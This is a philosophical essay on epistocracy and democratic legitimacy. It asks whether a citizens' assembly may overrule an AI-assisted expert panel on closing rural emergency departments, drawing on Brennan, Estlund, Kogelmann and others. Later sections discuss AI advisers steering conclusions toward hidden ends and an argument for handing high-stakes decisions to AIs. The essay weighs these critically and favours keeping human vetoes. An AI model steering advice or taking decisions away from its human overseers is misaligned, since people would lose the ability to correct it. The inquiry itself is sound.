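# Epistocracy, Democratic Legitimacy and Who May Overrule Better-Informed Judgment

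## What it means to overrule better-informed judgment

Epistocracy is rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Philosophers have argued about it since Plato, mostly by asking whether the wise should govern everyone else. A narrower question is whether a less-informed group should be able to overrule a better-informed group's conclusion on a single decision. Capable AI systems have made this question more pressing, because officials who consult them may come to know far more about a policy than the public that lives under it.

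Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to close four small emergency departments in a rural region and move their staff to one large hospital. A panel of officials and doctors studies the matter for several months, relying on AI systems to model travel times, staffing and survival rates, and recommends closure. The ministry has also convened a citizens' assembly, a body of people chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and recommend or decide. Its 101 members question witnesses over several weekends, use no AI, and vote against closure. The panel's recommendation is an AI-assisted conclusion, meaning one that people reached by relying on AI systems for analysis or advice. If the assembly's vote can displace that recommendation, the assembly is an overruling body.

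This case raises three questions that are easily confused: who is more likely to be right about the departments, who is entitled to decide, and who can correct the decision if it turns out badly. The assembly might be entitled to decide even if the panel is more likely to be right, and it might then decide wrongly. Once the departments have closed and the nurses have found other jobs, perhaps nobody can undo the mistake at a tolerable cost. Much of the theoretical dispute is about how these questions bear on one another. Jason Brennan argues that the more competent judgment should prevail, David Estlund that knowing better gives no right to rule, and Hélène Landemore that diverse groups judge better than able individuals.

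Some decisions can be settled by finding out who is right. Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* discusses an example from the philosopher Fabienne Peter, in which a town must decide whether to build a bridge. The example stipulates that the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable, which the town engineer is competent to judge. A vote on the bridge's stability would be pointless and dangerous. The hospital decision is partly similar, because experts can estimate survival rates. But somebody must also judge how large a gain in survival would justify leaving some villages an hour from help, which can't be determined from a survival model.

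### The basic terms

Jason Brennan's *Return of the Philosopher King?*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, defines a regime as epistocratic to the extent that it formally distributes power according to competence, skill and the good faith to act on that skill. A country that gave the vote only to people who passed an examination in politics would be a clear example. Brennan lists other forms, including extra votes for the better informed and an "epistocratic veto", which allows an expert body to strike down laws that a democratic body has passed. In the hospital case, the ordinary citizens hold the veto instead. The arrangement is not epistocratic while the panel only gives advice, but it becomes so if the panel's recommendation takes effect over the citizens' objection because its members know more.

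Political power is legitimate if exercising it over others is morally permissible. A tax office that deducts money from wages acts legitimately if it is morally permitted to take the money. Whether workers mind is a separate matter, called acceptance. "Legitimacy" is also used descriptively to mean acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) illustrates this use with the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it believed in it. Opinion polls measure acceptance. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. It does not follow from these results that the replacement would be permissible in China and impermissible in Britain.

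Authority is the power to create duties to obey. Two examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) show how it differs from expertise. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to do something, if the state that set it has authority. Advice can therefore be correct without creating a duty to follow it. On some views, a state can also have legitimacy without authority, because it may be justified in enforcing a rule that nobody has a duty to obey.

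Procedural legitimacy comes from how a decision was made, whether or not it is correct. The standard example is a jury trial. If a properly conducted trial ends in a conviction, the jailer should not free the prisoner just because he thinks the jury was wrong, and if it ends in an acquittal, the neighbours should not punish the defendant themselves. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that the verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, but would not if juries decided at random.

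Decision quality is how likely a procedure is to reach the correct decision, weighted by what is at stake when it errs. Because of this weighting, a procedure that is right more often can still have lower decision quality. Suppose one storm-warning service is wrong on 5 days in 100, always by missing a storm, and another is wrong on 10 days in 100, always by raising a false alarm. If a missed storm does twenty times the harm of a false alarm, the first service's errors do ten times as much harm as the second's (100 units against 10).

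### Substitution and blocking

An assembly can overrule a panel in two ways. Under *substitution*, the assembly's own answer becomes policy. If its members prefer to close two departments and enlarge the other two, the ministry does that. Under *blocking*, the assembly can only reject the recommendation, and the existing policy stays. All four departments remain open as they were, and the panel may make another proposal.

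Dahl (1998) observes in *On Democracy* that you may have good reason to follow your doctor's advice without giving her the power to decide whether you undergo the treatment. A patient who declines an operation has blocked it, but one who writes her own prescription has substituted her judgment for the doctor's, and most people would want to know much more about her before approving. Dahl's argument supports the power to refuse treatment much more directly than it supports the power to prescribe for oneself.

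When a blocking body intervenes, the only mistake it can make is to keep an existing policy that is worse than the proposed one. A substituting body can make that mistake too, and it can also introduce a policy worse than both. Blocking can still do harm. If the four departments are so short of staff that patients die in them, a vote to keep them open leads to more deaths, and an assembly that could block every proposal could preserve the status quo indefinitely. When the only choice is between closing the departments and leaving them alone, the two powers have the same effect, because a vote against closure keeps the departments open under either rule. The powers differ most when the panel recommends no change, because a blocking body then has nothing to block.

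### Better and worse answers

Calling one body better informed, or saying that it made a mistake, assumes that political questions can have better and worse answers. This assumption is weaker than it sounds. Estlund uses "political truth" to mean only that if, say, gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. This doesn't imply anything about who knows which claims are true. Hannon accepts a similarly weak assumption, that some political choices can be made well or badly.

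Brennan and Estlund both need the premise that some political outcomes are better than others, though they disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. Estlund divides the usual defence of epistocracy into three tenets: that at least some political questions have correct answers, that some citizens know more of those answers or are more reliable at finding them, and that this superior knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority over the rest. He accepts the first two and rejects the third. Brennan's Bleeding Heart Libertarians excerpt also rejects the third, and he favours epistocracy for other reasons. But he holds that the choice between democracy and epistocracy depends on which would perform better in the real world, and neither could perform better if all outcomes were equally good.

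Estlund also concludes that political decisions can be right or wrong, but he starts from the value of democracy. If voting were valuable only because it is fair, he argues, a government could skip campaigns and debates and toss a coin, which also gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. Almost no one would accept rule by coin toss. The natural explanation is that people expect a vote to draw on some intelligence, perhaps not very much, and so to do better than chance, which makes sense only if there is a right answer to find.

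Some theorists of democracy try to do without the assumption. They argue that citizens disagree so deeply about what counts as a good outcome that they share no standard for grading decisions, and that legitimacy must therefore rest on the procedure alone. This disagreement shows that people cannot agree on which answer is better, or on who is best placed to say, but it doesn't follow that closing the departments and keeping them open are equally good. Estlund's position depends on this distinction, because he grants that experts on political questions exist but doubts that everyone could reasonably be expected to recognise them.

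### From Plato to Dahl

The worry that democracy hands decisions to people who do not understand them is about as old as political philosophy. In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato imagined a city ruled by philosophers drawn from a specially trained class of guardians. Supporters of this idea still use much the same analogies, arguing that since nobody votes on how to treat an illness or steer a ship, there is no reason to vote on how to govern. Scholars still debate whether Plato meant the proposal seriously. Aristotle answered, and Brennan agrees, that rule by philosopher-kings would be best but that no such people exist.

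In the nineteenth century, Mill proposed a compromise in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He thought that everyone with an interest in public affairs should have a voice, but not that everyone's should be equal. He imagined two people with a shared interest in some business who disagree about it, so that one has to give way. He asked whether it would be more unjust for the better judgment to yield to the worse or the worse to the better. His solution was plural voting, which would give extra votes to the better educated. He wanted to identify them through examinations open to even the poorest person. Until a trustworthy system of examinations existed, he would have used occupation as a rough test, so a foreman might have more votes than a labourer. He accepted property as a test only as a temporary makeshift. Many interpreters have read plural voting as a measure for the transition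 to universal suffrage, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this. Mill's own words support the paper, since he calls equal voting wrong in principle and says he would defend plural voting even if his best hopes for equal suffrage came true.

Mill insisted, however, that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh the rest of the community combined, because they would then legislate in their own interest. He thought the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". A rule that let the hospital panel overrule everyone else would breach that limit. But his scheme does not quite fit the hospital case. He believed weighted votes spared everyone a complete sacrifice of opinion, since each opinion still counts for something in the total. When the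 departments must either close or stay open, the losing side gets none of what it wanted.

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, gave the twentieth century's best-known reply to Plato. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he seriously considered whether public affairs are so complex that they call for guardians, an elite with both the knowledge to see the public good and the virtue to pursue it. In *On Democracy*, he rejected guardianship and argued that experts should advise rather than rule. Governing involves ethical judgments and trade-offs between good ends, which need scientific knowledge but can never be settled by it alone. Even when people agree on the ends, they are usually uncertain about the means. Knowledge also doesn't protect people from the temptations of power, so a wise elite is likely to become despotic within a few years or generations. And somebody would have to choose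 the first guardians, decide who succeeds them and find a way to remove bad ones.

Dahl concludes that no adults are so definitely better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority over the government. A health ministry that follows its expert panel on one question does not give the panel that authority, and Dahl expressly allows delegating subordinate decisions to experts. His argument therefore counts against a panel that nobody can ever overrule, but it does not show that a particular assembly should overrule a particular panel.

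### What AI changes

Dahl's guardians were human, and several of his objections draw on ordinary human limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks which of these objections would still hold if the ruler were a superintelligent system that had the knowledge Dahl thought no group could have. Rost answers that theories of government have assumed, without saying so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow reasons to demand them, and to tell when a decision is arbitrary to contest it. One standard, judging an authority by its track record, does not require citizens to follow its reasoning, but they must still be able to assess the record independently.

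The hospital panel is a much milder case, since people are in charge and AI systems assist them. Some of the difficulty still applies. Citizens have always had to rely on experts whose work they could not check in detail, but they could at least question someone who understood it. If the panel's members cannot reconstruct why a model favours closure, the assembly has no one to question who understands the reasoning. A track record would help if forecasts were frequent and their results soon visible, but a region closes its emergency departments perhaps once in a generation.

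The other change concerns steering, which is when an adviser pushes conclusions toward its own or its maker's ends, by design or by accident. A company that sells mostly to large hospitals might build a system whose analyses favor large hospitals. Training data that covers small departments badly could produce the same bias unintentionally. Human advisers have interests too, and Lechterman notes that automated politicians would be hard to bribe and would never tire. But he also lists bias, hacking and human manipulation among the reasons current systems would be untrustworthy governors. Dahl feared that the people who hold power would be corrupted, but when a panel relies on an AI adviser, even honest members can pass on a steered conclusion without knowing it.

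Lechterman adds that anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to drop this objection if engineers overcame the faults. For now, the objection bears mainly on who can correct a mistake. Rost proposes that identifiable human institutions should hold the power to override an artificial authority, and that using this power should not require abilities they lack. A citizens' assembly easily meets the second condition, since 101 people can vote against a recommendation even if they cannot follow the model behind it. It is much less certain that they would reject steered recommendations more often than sound ones.

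## Brennan's case that the more competent judgment should prevail

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, starts from criminal trials. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines three juries that all convict. The first paid no attention to the trial, the second followed some of the evidence but decided by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third convicted the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that, even if the defendant is guilty, the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, and a government that knew how the jurors had reached them would act unjustly by enforcing them.

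Brennan generalises the point into the *competence principle*, which holds that it is unjust to deprive people of life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their life prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made by any body in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The principle therefore applies to each decision as well as to the people who make it. If a jury decides dozens of cases carefully and one carelessly, the defendant in the careless case can fairly object that the jury's care in the other cases does not help him.

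Brennan's reason for the principle is that careless decisions expose people to undue risk. Suppose he has bronchitis, and his doctor consults a witch doctor, who finds the name of a drug in some burnt fat and alphabet soup. Even if the drug is the right one, the doctor has done wrong by relying on such a method. Brennan thinks the situation would be intolerable if the doctor could also force him to take the drug.

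Governments, like juries, impose their decisions by force, and the decisions are often momentous. Most people already accept that judges and police officers must be competent for this reason. Brennan extends the requirement to voters, because they choose the people who hold those powers. Each vote carries a small amount of power over everyone else, and Brennan thinks nobody has a basic right to that power. Someone might reply that only the electorate as a whole has to be competent. Brennan answers that we would not accept this defense of a jury if several of its members turned out to be racists. He sets aside the mathematical arguments that a large group can judge well even when most of its members know little.

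The analogy between juries and electorates is weakest on evidence. In Brennan's imagined cases, the bad jurors and bad electorates admit how they decided, or someone finds strong evidence of it. After a real election, nobody can tell which votes were careless or whether they changed the result, so Brennan has to rely on research about voters in general to extend his argument from juries to electorates.

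### What voters know

Brennan summarised this research in the Los Angeles Times (2016). Hundreds of surveys over 60 years, he wrote, have found that the median American voter is ignorant or misinformed about basic facts, such as the unemployment rate and whether it is rising. He blames incentives rather than stupidity. If a philanthropist offered you $10 million for passing an introductory economics course, you would probably study. If the offer were only a 1 in 100 million chance of that prize, worth ten cents on average, you wouldn't bother. A single vote is about as unlikely to change anything, so most people have little reason to study politics.

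Voters' knowledge varies widely around the average. Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024) note in *Democracy and Knowledge* that some voters in the sources Brennan uses in *Against Democracy* are very well informed, while others are worse than ignorant because their beliefs are systematically false. Systematic errors matter more to his case than ignorance does, since random errors in a large electorate might cancel out. Brennan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics, and the political scientist Scott Althaus, who estimated that a fully informed American public would want systematically different policies. He also cites work by Andrew Healy showing that voters punish incumbents for bad weather.

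The implications of these findings are less clear. They are mostly American and at least a decade old, and they do not favor epistocracy over other remedies. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), a critical essay, groups Brennan with Caplan and the legal scholar Ilya Somin. All three regard voter ignorance as incurable, but Caplan prefers markets, Somin would limit what democracies can decide, and Brennan would redistribute voting power.

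The incentive argument also applies much less to a small assembly. If the other 100 members of the hospital assembly were each equally likely to vote either way, a member would have about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote. If each of them had a 60% chance of voting for the same side, that chance would fall to about 1%, still far higher than in a national election.

### Exams, lotteries and simulated publics

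Brennan's simplest proposal is to require citizens to pass an exam in basic social science and knowledge of the candidates before they can vote. He admits that reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line. He therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that an exam would fail Estlund's qualified acceptability requirement, under which a justification for power must be acceptable to every qualified (not unreasonable) point of view. But he thinks voting-age laws fail it too, because they exclude some competent seventeen-year-olds and admit many incompetent adults. He concludes that a well-run exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. That comparison assumes real electorates are nearly as bad as his three juries, and the survey evidence does not establish this.

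He is more cautious about results. Parties might rig the exam, and the countries that most need a good exam may be the least able to run one. He suggests starting small, perhaps in New Hampshire.

A second proposal is the "enfranchisement lottery". Shortly before an election, the state would choose 10,000 citizens at random. Only they could vote, after completing an exercise to build their competence. Apart from its size, this is close to a citizens' assembly.

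The most elaborate proposal is *enlightened preference voting*, which Brennan also calls government by simulated oracle. Every citizen votes, gives demographic information and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how preferences vary with test scores among demographically similar people. They use this to estimate what the whole population would choose if everyone had a top score but was otherwise unchanged, and that choice becomes the decision.

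Suppose a region held such a vote on closing the four emergency departments, with these invented results:

| Group | Share of voters | Support for closure, low scorers | Support for closure, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Townspeople | 60% | 40% | 70% |

If three-quarters of each group score low, 15% of villagers and 47.5% of townspeople vote for closure. That is 34.5% of all voters, so an ordinary referendum would keep the departments open. The simulation assigns everyone the preferences of the high scorers in their own group. Support for closure then rises to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%, and the departments close.

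The villagers still count for 40% of the simulated public, however few of them pass the test. This is Brennan's answer to the worry that a knowledge test would hand power to privileged groups. But the method treats the whole difference between low and high scorers as an effect of knowledge. Perhaps the high-scoring villagers are more likely to own a car, and so mind less about a distant hospital. Unless the statisticians ask about cars, they will attribute these villagers' support for closure to knowledge when it comes from owning a car.

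In a 2008 Econlib post, an admirer of this research says that enlightened preferences are generally more socially liberal and economically conservative than actual ones. He admits that the same method could be used to correct what people buy. *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy* makes the reverse argument, that anyone who would tax soda for people's own good should also accept limits on how people vote. The method can also be used to inform voters without overriding them. Cardiff University's *How to vote well* points British voters to a tool that estimates how they would have voted if fully informed.

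### The epistocratic veto

Brennan's remaining proposal, an epistocratic veto over new laws, is closest to the hospital case. Everyone keeps an equal vote, and any citizen who passes a competency test can join the council that holds the veto. Brennan stresses that the council could not make laws, appoint officials or issue regulations. Caplan has similarly proposed letting the US Council of Economic Advisers veto "uneconomical" legislation.

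Such a council could strike down a law that obliged the ministry to keep all four departments open, but it could not order the ministry to close them. If the assembly in the hospital case can only block, it has the same power in the opposite direction. Brennan would therefore have to object to a citizens' veto on the ground that the citizens are too incompetent to hold one, not just because it is a veto. A country could have both vetoes, but a proposal would then need the consent of both bodies, and bad existing policies would survive more often.

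### Is the assembly competent enough?

Brennan agrees with Estlund that superior knowledge gives nobody authority over others, so he relies instead on what he calls the "anti-authority tenet", which holds that when some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies not giving them authority over others. The tenet gives more competent citizens no special claim to authority.

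So the competence principle forbids an incompetent body from overruling a better-informed one, but it does not forbid a competent body from doing so. Juries routinely overrule better-informed witnesses, for example by acquitting after a forensic scientist has testified for the prosecution. Brennan's 2016 book describes competent voters as people who act on widely available good information, avoid superstition and systematic error, weigh evidence in a moderately rational way, and look for better information when the stakes are high. He adds that their information need not be the best available. An assembly that has questioned witnesses for several weekends could meet this standard without using AI. It would fail if its members refused to look at the panel's survival estimates, or rejected them because of a rumour that the doctors had taken bribes.

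The standard could become harder to meet. Operating without an X-ray was not negligent in 1890, but it would be today. As AI analysis becomes cheap and reliable, "widely available" information will include it, and ignoring it will look more like carelessness. Even then, the assembly would have to take the analysis seriously but could still vote against closure.

The panel has to meet the same standard. If its members adopt a model's output that they cannot assess, they are uncomfortably similar to the doctor with the alphabet soup, though a model with a good record is a better guide than soup. A reader commenting on AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) describes a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI's briefings, and suspects that this is a disguised way of handing over the decisions. If the panel works like that president, we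 can infer little about its recommendation from its members' own competence.

Brennan's other argument, that we should choose whichever system performs better, is more favourable to the panel. By that standard, the assembly should not be able to overrule the panel if its interventions make decisions worse on the whole, even if every assembly member is competent. Whether they do depends on how accurate each body is and when the assembly intervenes. The claim that the *more* competent judgment should prevail rests on this comparison of results, and the jury analogy cannot establish it.

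### Raz's service conception of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also compares judgments, but person by person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people under them. A directive binds someone if following it, rather than her own judgment, would help her better do what she already has reason to do. For example, a skier has reason to avoid avalanches, so if a mountain guide judges snow better than she does, she should take the route he tells her to take. His instruction also replaces her own assessment of the snow, because weighing one against the other would lose her much of the benefit of having a guide.

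Authority of this kind can hold on some questions and not others. The assembly's members have reason to want patients to survive, and they would probably serve that aim better by accepting the panel's survival estimates than by making their own. They may also have reason to care about frightened parents driving a long way at night, or about a village that loses its largest employer. A good record in predicting deaths does not show that the panel weighs these concerns better than the members do. Raz also excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example, but it is debatable whether a community's choice about its hospital is similar.

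In a later essay, Raz added that people must be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions. Someone who cannot tell good guides from bad ones gains little from having good ones available. For most people, the practical way to tell is to look at a guide's record. The panel therefore has a stronger claim to authority over questions on which its past answers can be checked, and a weaker one over the decision to close.

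### Finding the competent

Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, objects to epistocracy on the grounds that nobody can identify the epistocrats. Kogelmann points out that a well-informed, clear-thinking electorate could still vote for racial segregation, or vote to give itself the property of people who have no vote. Brennan counts both as failures of competence, so on his account a competent voter must also know what is morally permissible and be motivated to act on it. An exam can test economics and perhaps moral reasoning, but it cannot test motivation, because people will say yes if asked whether they try to act justly.

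The state might instead look for a trait that usually accompanies good motives. Suppose volunteers tend to be morally motivated, and the state requires people to volunteer for a certain number of hours before they can vote. People who want to vote for other reasons will start volunteering, and after a few elections volunteering will be a very weak sign of good motives.

Brennan replies that research shows most voters already vote for what they take to be the national interest. Kogelmann reviewed the studies Brennan cites and found weaker support than he claims. Several concern opinions rather than votes. They tend to show that material self-interest explains those opinions poorly, but in some, party loyalty and racial prejudice are better explanations, and neither is a moral motive.

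Brennan could settle for an exam that screens out ignorant and irrational voters but not those with bad motives. Kogelmann answers that removing only some flaws may not improve the result, just as a car with two mechanical flaws can crash more often than a car with five. If the people who pass come mostly from one social group and vote for its interests, an exam could produce more injustice than it prevents. Nonvoters in a democracy have some protection because politicians know they might vote next time. People barred from voting would lack that protection. But Kogelmann says he doesn't know which system would commit more injustice, and that there isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

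Brennan's principle is therefore easier to defend than his institutions. Courts can disqualify biased jurors and overturn verdicts after misconduct without being able to identify the best jurors. Similarly, the competence principle requires only detecting gross incompetence, which is much easier than certifying full competence.

In the hospital case, Kogelmann's argument counts more against the panel than against the assembly. Choosing 101 people by lot doesn't require anyone to identify the competent, and nobody can acquire a trait that gets them chosen. The panel's claim to prevail depends on its members being both able and well motivated. Their qualifications are good evidence of ability, but weak evidence of good motives if half of them expect to work in the enlarged hospital. Villagers in the assembly have interests too, but a fair lottery would tend to seat people with each interest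 roughly in proportion to their numbers. Kogelmann also cites an experiment in which a 1 in 11 chance of being decisive was low enough that some otherwise selfish people voted morally. The chance in an evenly divided assembly is slightly lower, at 8%. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that an assembly of this size might give its members a reason to study the question without making all of them vote selfishly.

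### Elections as a filter for competence

Brennan and most of his critics assume that we must choose between democracy and epistocracy. Landa and Pevnick reject this assumption in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*. They argue that a well-designed representative democracy already gives power to especially competent people, without requiring a test.

It does this partly by changing the people who hold office. A legislator's vote is far more likely to matter than an ordinary citizen's, so she has more reason to study the issue, and she can lose her seat if the results are bad. This would work even if everyone began equally competent, so nobody has to agree on who is competent. Elections can also select better people over time, because voters can keep replacing those who perform poorly. Both mechanisms require voters only to judge results, and it is easier to see that the economy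 is doing badly than to know how to fix it.

Healy's findings about the weather pose a problem for this account, since voters who blame politicians for a drought are not judging results very well. Landa and Pevnick also say that they are describing what good institutions could achieve, and that many existing democracies fall short. Their argument gives Brennan a better alternative to compare with epistocracy, but it does not show that current electorates choose competent rulers.

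Landa and Pevnick raise two problems for the citizens' assembly. Members chosen by lot have real influence, but voters can't remove them, and Landa and Pevnick suspect that influence without accountability may be worse than having neither. They also doubt that a body can decide one issue well without considering others. For example, a randomly chosen assembly on public healthcare has no good way to judge what its preferred plan would take from schools or defence. The hospital panel has the same two problems. On their view, an elected minister or legislature that can see the whole budget should make the final decision, and the panel and the assembly should advise.

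Emergency departments are a hard case for accountability, however, because people notice when one closes but not when a better-staffed hospital saves more patients. Those extra survivors appear only in statistics, perhaps years later, and none of them knows that they would otherwise have died. A minister who faces an election next spring therefore has a strong reason to keep the departments open whatever the evidence. Landa and Pevnick recognise that officials may pander to voters in this way, and that the temptation grows the longer a policy takes to show results.

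### Can performance tests identify competent AI advice?

AI systems might ease Kogelmann's problem, because testers can put the same questions to them repeatedly. Testing is straightforward for factual questions, since the system can record a forecast and someone can later check what happened. If one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another 80%, about 200 forecasts each will usually be enough to tell which is more accurate. A region's ambulances could provide 200 journey times in a few days, but it would take fifty years to collect 200 annual survival rates from four departments.

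Forecasting is also less prone to the decay that Kogelmann describes. A developer can train a system to pass a published exam, much as people could volunteer to get the vote, but can't train it on events that haven't happened yet. Still, a good score measures only the system's forecasting. The panel decides which questions to ask the system and what to do with the answers, so the panel needs its own track record.

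No later event can show whether the answer to a moral question was right. A philosophy exam for AI systems could show that they reason carefully or that they agree with philosophers, but philosophers disagree about how to weigh lives against other goods. A system's claim that it wants to do right is also no better evidence of its motives than a voter's. But researchers can examine the inner workings of an AI system in ways they cannot examine a voter's. If those methods became reliable enough to reveal a system's aims, Kogelmann's objection would be weaker for machines than for people.

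Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that morally reflective AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, but it is a personal guest post and does not state Forethought's position. His reasons resemble Brennan's. He expects future AIs to be wiser, more virtuous and faster than people, and he finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results.

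Brennan also argues directly against a human veto. Giving "a rank amateur" a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would not improve Carlsen's play, and he thinks the same will be true of humans who can veto the decisions of wiser AIs. The comparison works for questions with a fixed aim, as in chess, where both players know what counts as winning. The panel and the assembly may disagree about what counts as success. Vetoes also work differently in chess, because a player whose move is vetoed has to make another one. A blocked hospital plan leaves the existing departments in place, which may be better or worse than the panel's second choice.

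Adelstein's stronger argument is that a human veto would most often block the advice that corrects our worst errors, because people accept moral corrections that require little change and resist those that go against their habits. If he is right, this is a serious drawback of any overruling body. But a steered recommendation could seem just as strange and unwelcome as a wise one, and people who cannot tell the two apart have a good reason to keep the veto.

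Adelstein largely concedes this in the conditions he sets for any handoff. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, proof of their philosophical ability, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. He thinks current systems' preferences are not stable enough, and he expects a period in which humans make the important decisions in consultation with AI. The hospital panel belongs to that period, so his essay does not support barring the assembly from overruling the panel's recommendation today.

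Commenters on the Forethought page doubted that the conditions could be met. One posted an objection, written by an AI system at his request, that there is no agreed benchmark for moral truth and so no way to verify that a system has found it. Another feared that whoever controlled the systems could capture every institution at once. Adelstein replied that his claim is conditional, and that he favours a handoff only to systems that really are wise and virtuous.

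He would also like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take decisions back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives a related reason to keep human decision-making institutions running, which is that the AIs themselves might return decisions to people. In either case, those institutions must still be able to use the power they get back, and a citizens' assembly that had spent thirty years approving whatever the panel recommended would be badly out of practice.

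## Estlund's case that knowing better gives no right to rule

Kogelmann doubts that anyone can identify the competent, and Adelstein wants proof of competence before people hand over decisions. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues that even a successful search for the wisest people would not settle who may decide. Suppose the hospital panel really does judge better than everyone else in the region, and all its members act in good faith. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, still denies that it may rule on that ground. His argument has five steps:

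1. Some political decisions are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone made the decision.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions meet those standards.
3. Nobody may rule others by force without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view.
4. Whichever group someone proposes as the wisest, some qualified point of view can deny that it would rule more wisely.
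5. So the group's superior wisdom, even if it is real, does not justify its rule.

Estlund concedes a good deal to Plato in the first two steps. Many democrats would like to reject the claim that some people know better, but Estlund thinks most of their reasons are confused. The claim does not imply that anyone is infallible, or that people would agree on who the wise are. It is also compatible with moral equality, because people can deserve equal respect even if upbringing and schooling have given some of them better judgment. The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth steps.

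### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund calls the inference from "she would rule better" to "she may rule" the *expert/boss fallacy*. He replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients usually consent to what their doctors do, but most people have never consented to their government, so political experts would need some other basis for their power.

Religion shows why knowledge alone is a poor basis for a right to rule. Suppose one religion is true and its teachings settle what the state should do. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, that religion's followers could rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt it. Hardly anyone accepts this, whatever they believe about God.

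Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, replies that expertise sometimes does make someone boss. After a road accident, the one bystander who knows first aid usually takes charge, and the others should do as she tells them. Estlund can accept this example because everyone at the scene wants the casualty to live, and no reasonable bystander would deny that first-aid training helps. She also could not lock up a bystander who refused to follow her instructions. But the example shows that expertise can create duties, so Estlund has to explain what is different about politics.

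### Which objections count

His explanation is the qualified acceptability requirement, the third step of the argument, which lies between two simpler rules. One would let any objection defeat a justification, so a man who thought women inferior could make universal suffrage illegitimate just by objecting to it. Estlund gives such objections no moral weight. The other would count only true objections, which Estlund thinks would permit too much coercion. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, the state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine. An atheist's point of view can therefore be qualified even if it is mistaken.

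Estlund never says exactly which views are qualified. He excludes crazy and vicious views, allows that there may be other exclusions, and draws the line case by case as his argument requires. He also raises the difficulty that a person's refusal of sex is decisive even when the reason for it is foolish or bigoted. So bad reasons don't always cancel an objection, and it takes an argument to show that they do in politics. Estlund responds that acceptability to all qualified views is only a necessary condition for legitimacy, which might require more.

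Jay points out that Estlund also admits he has not shown the requirement to be true. He defends it mostly by answering objections, and Jay suspects that Estlund's real motive is a prior wish to avoid epistocracy. The criticism is fair, because little in the book would compel someone who rejects the requirement to accept it. The requirement's main support is that it explains judgments many people already hold, such as the one about the pope.

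The requirement applies to legitimacy, which for Estlund mainly concerns violence, imprisonment and the threat of either. Closing an emergency department does not directly force anyone to do anything. But the state would collect taxes to run the enlarged hospital, and the police would remove villagers who occupied the old building, so the closure still needs a justification that meets the requirement.

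### Invidious comparisons and hidden biases

Estlund uses the term "invidious comparison" for a claim that some citizens are politically wiser than others, and he argues that no such claim can justify giving those citizens more power. Mill's plural voting is the hardest case for him, because almost everyone agrees that education improves political judgment. Estlund grants that, for some kind of education, no one could reasonably deny that a population that had it would rule more wisely. This seems to imply that people who already have this education would rule more wisely than the rest, and so should have more votes.

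Estlund blocks this inference with the *demographic objection*. Educated people may disproportionately have other traits that damage their judgment more than education improves it. Suppose people start with a 60% chance of judging hospital plans correctly, and schooling adds 10 percentage points. If most educated people live in the city, and ignorance of rural life lowers their chance by 15 points, they will be right only 55% of the time. More schooling would improve the whole population's judgment, but giving power to people who are already educated would make decisions worse.

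If educated people are disproportionately rich, white or male, or too few belong to some religion, an epistocrat could propose giving extra votes to a sample of them that matches the population in those respects. But the state can't correct biases that it can't measure. The sample might contain a higher proportion of racists than the general population, for example, and there may be no practical way to find out. Estlund calls such traits *empirically latent features*. An objector might also suspect that education is correlated with some damaging trait without being able to say which. Estlund calls these *conjectural features*. Given the history of arrangements that privileged some citizens over others, he thinks even this suspicion need not be crazy or ill-willed, and he doubts that there is another good reason to disqualify it. If the suspicion is qualified, it defeats the case for extra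 votes whether or not it is true.

The hospital panel faces the same objection. Its doctors may have trained in large hospitals and come to see small ones as dangerous. The ministry could appoint some rural doctors, but a villager could still suspect that years of medical training lead people to undervalue whatever they cannot measure.

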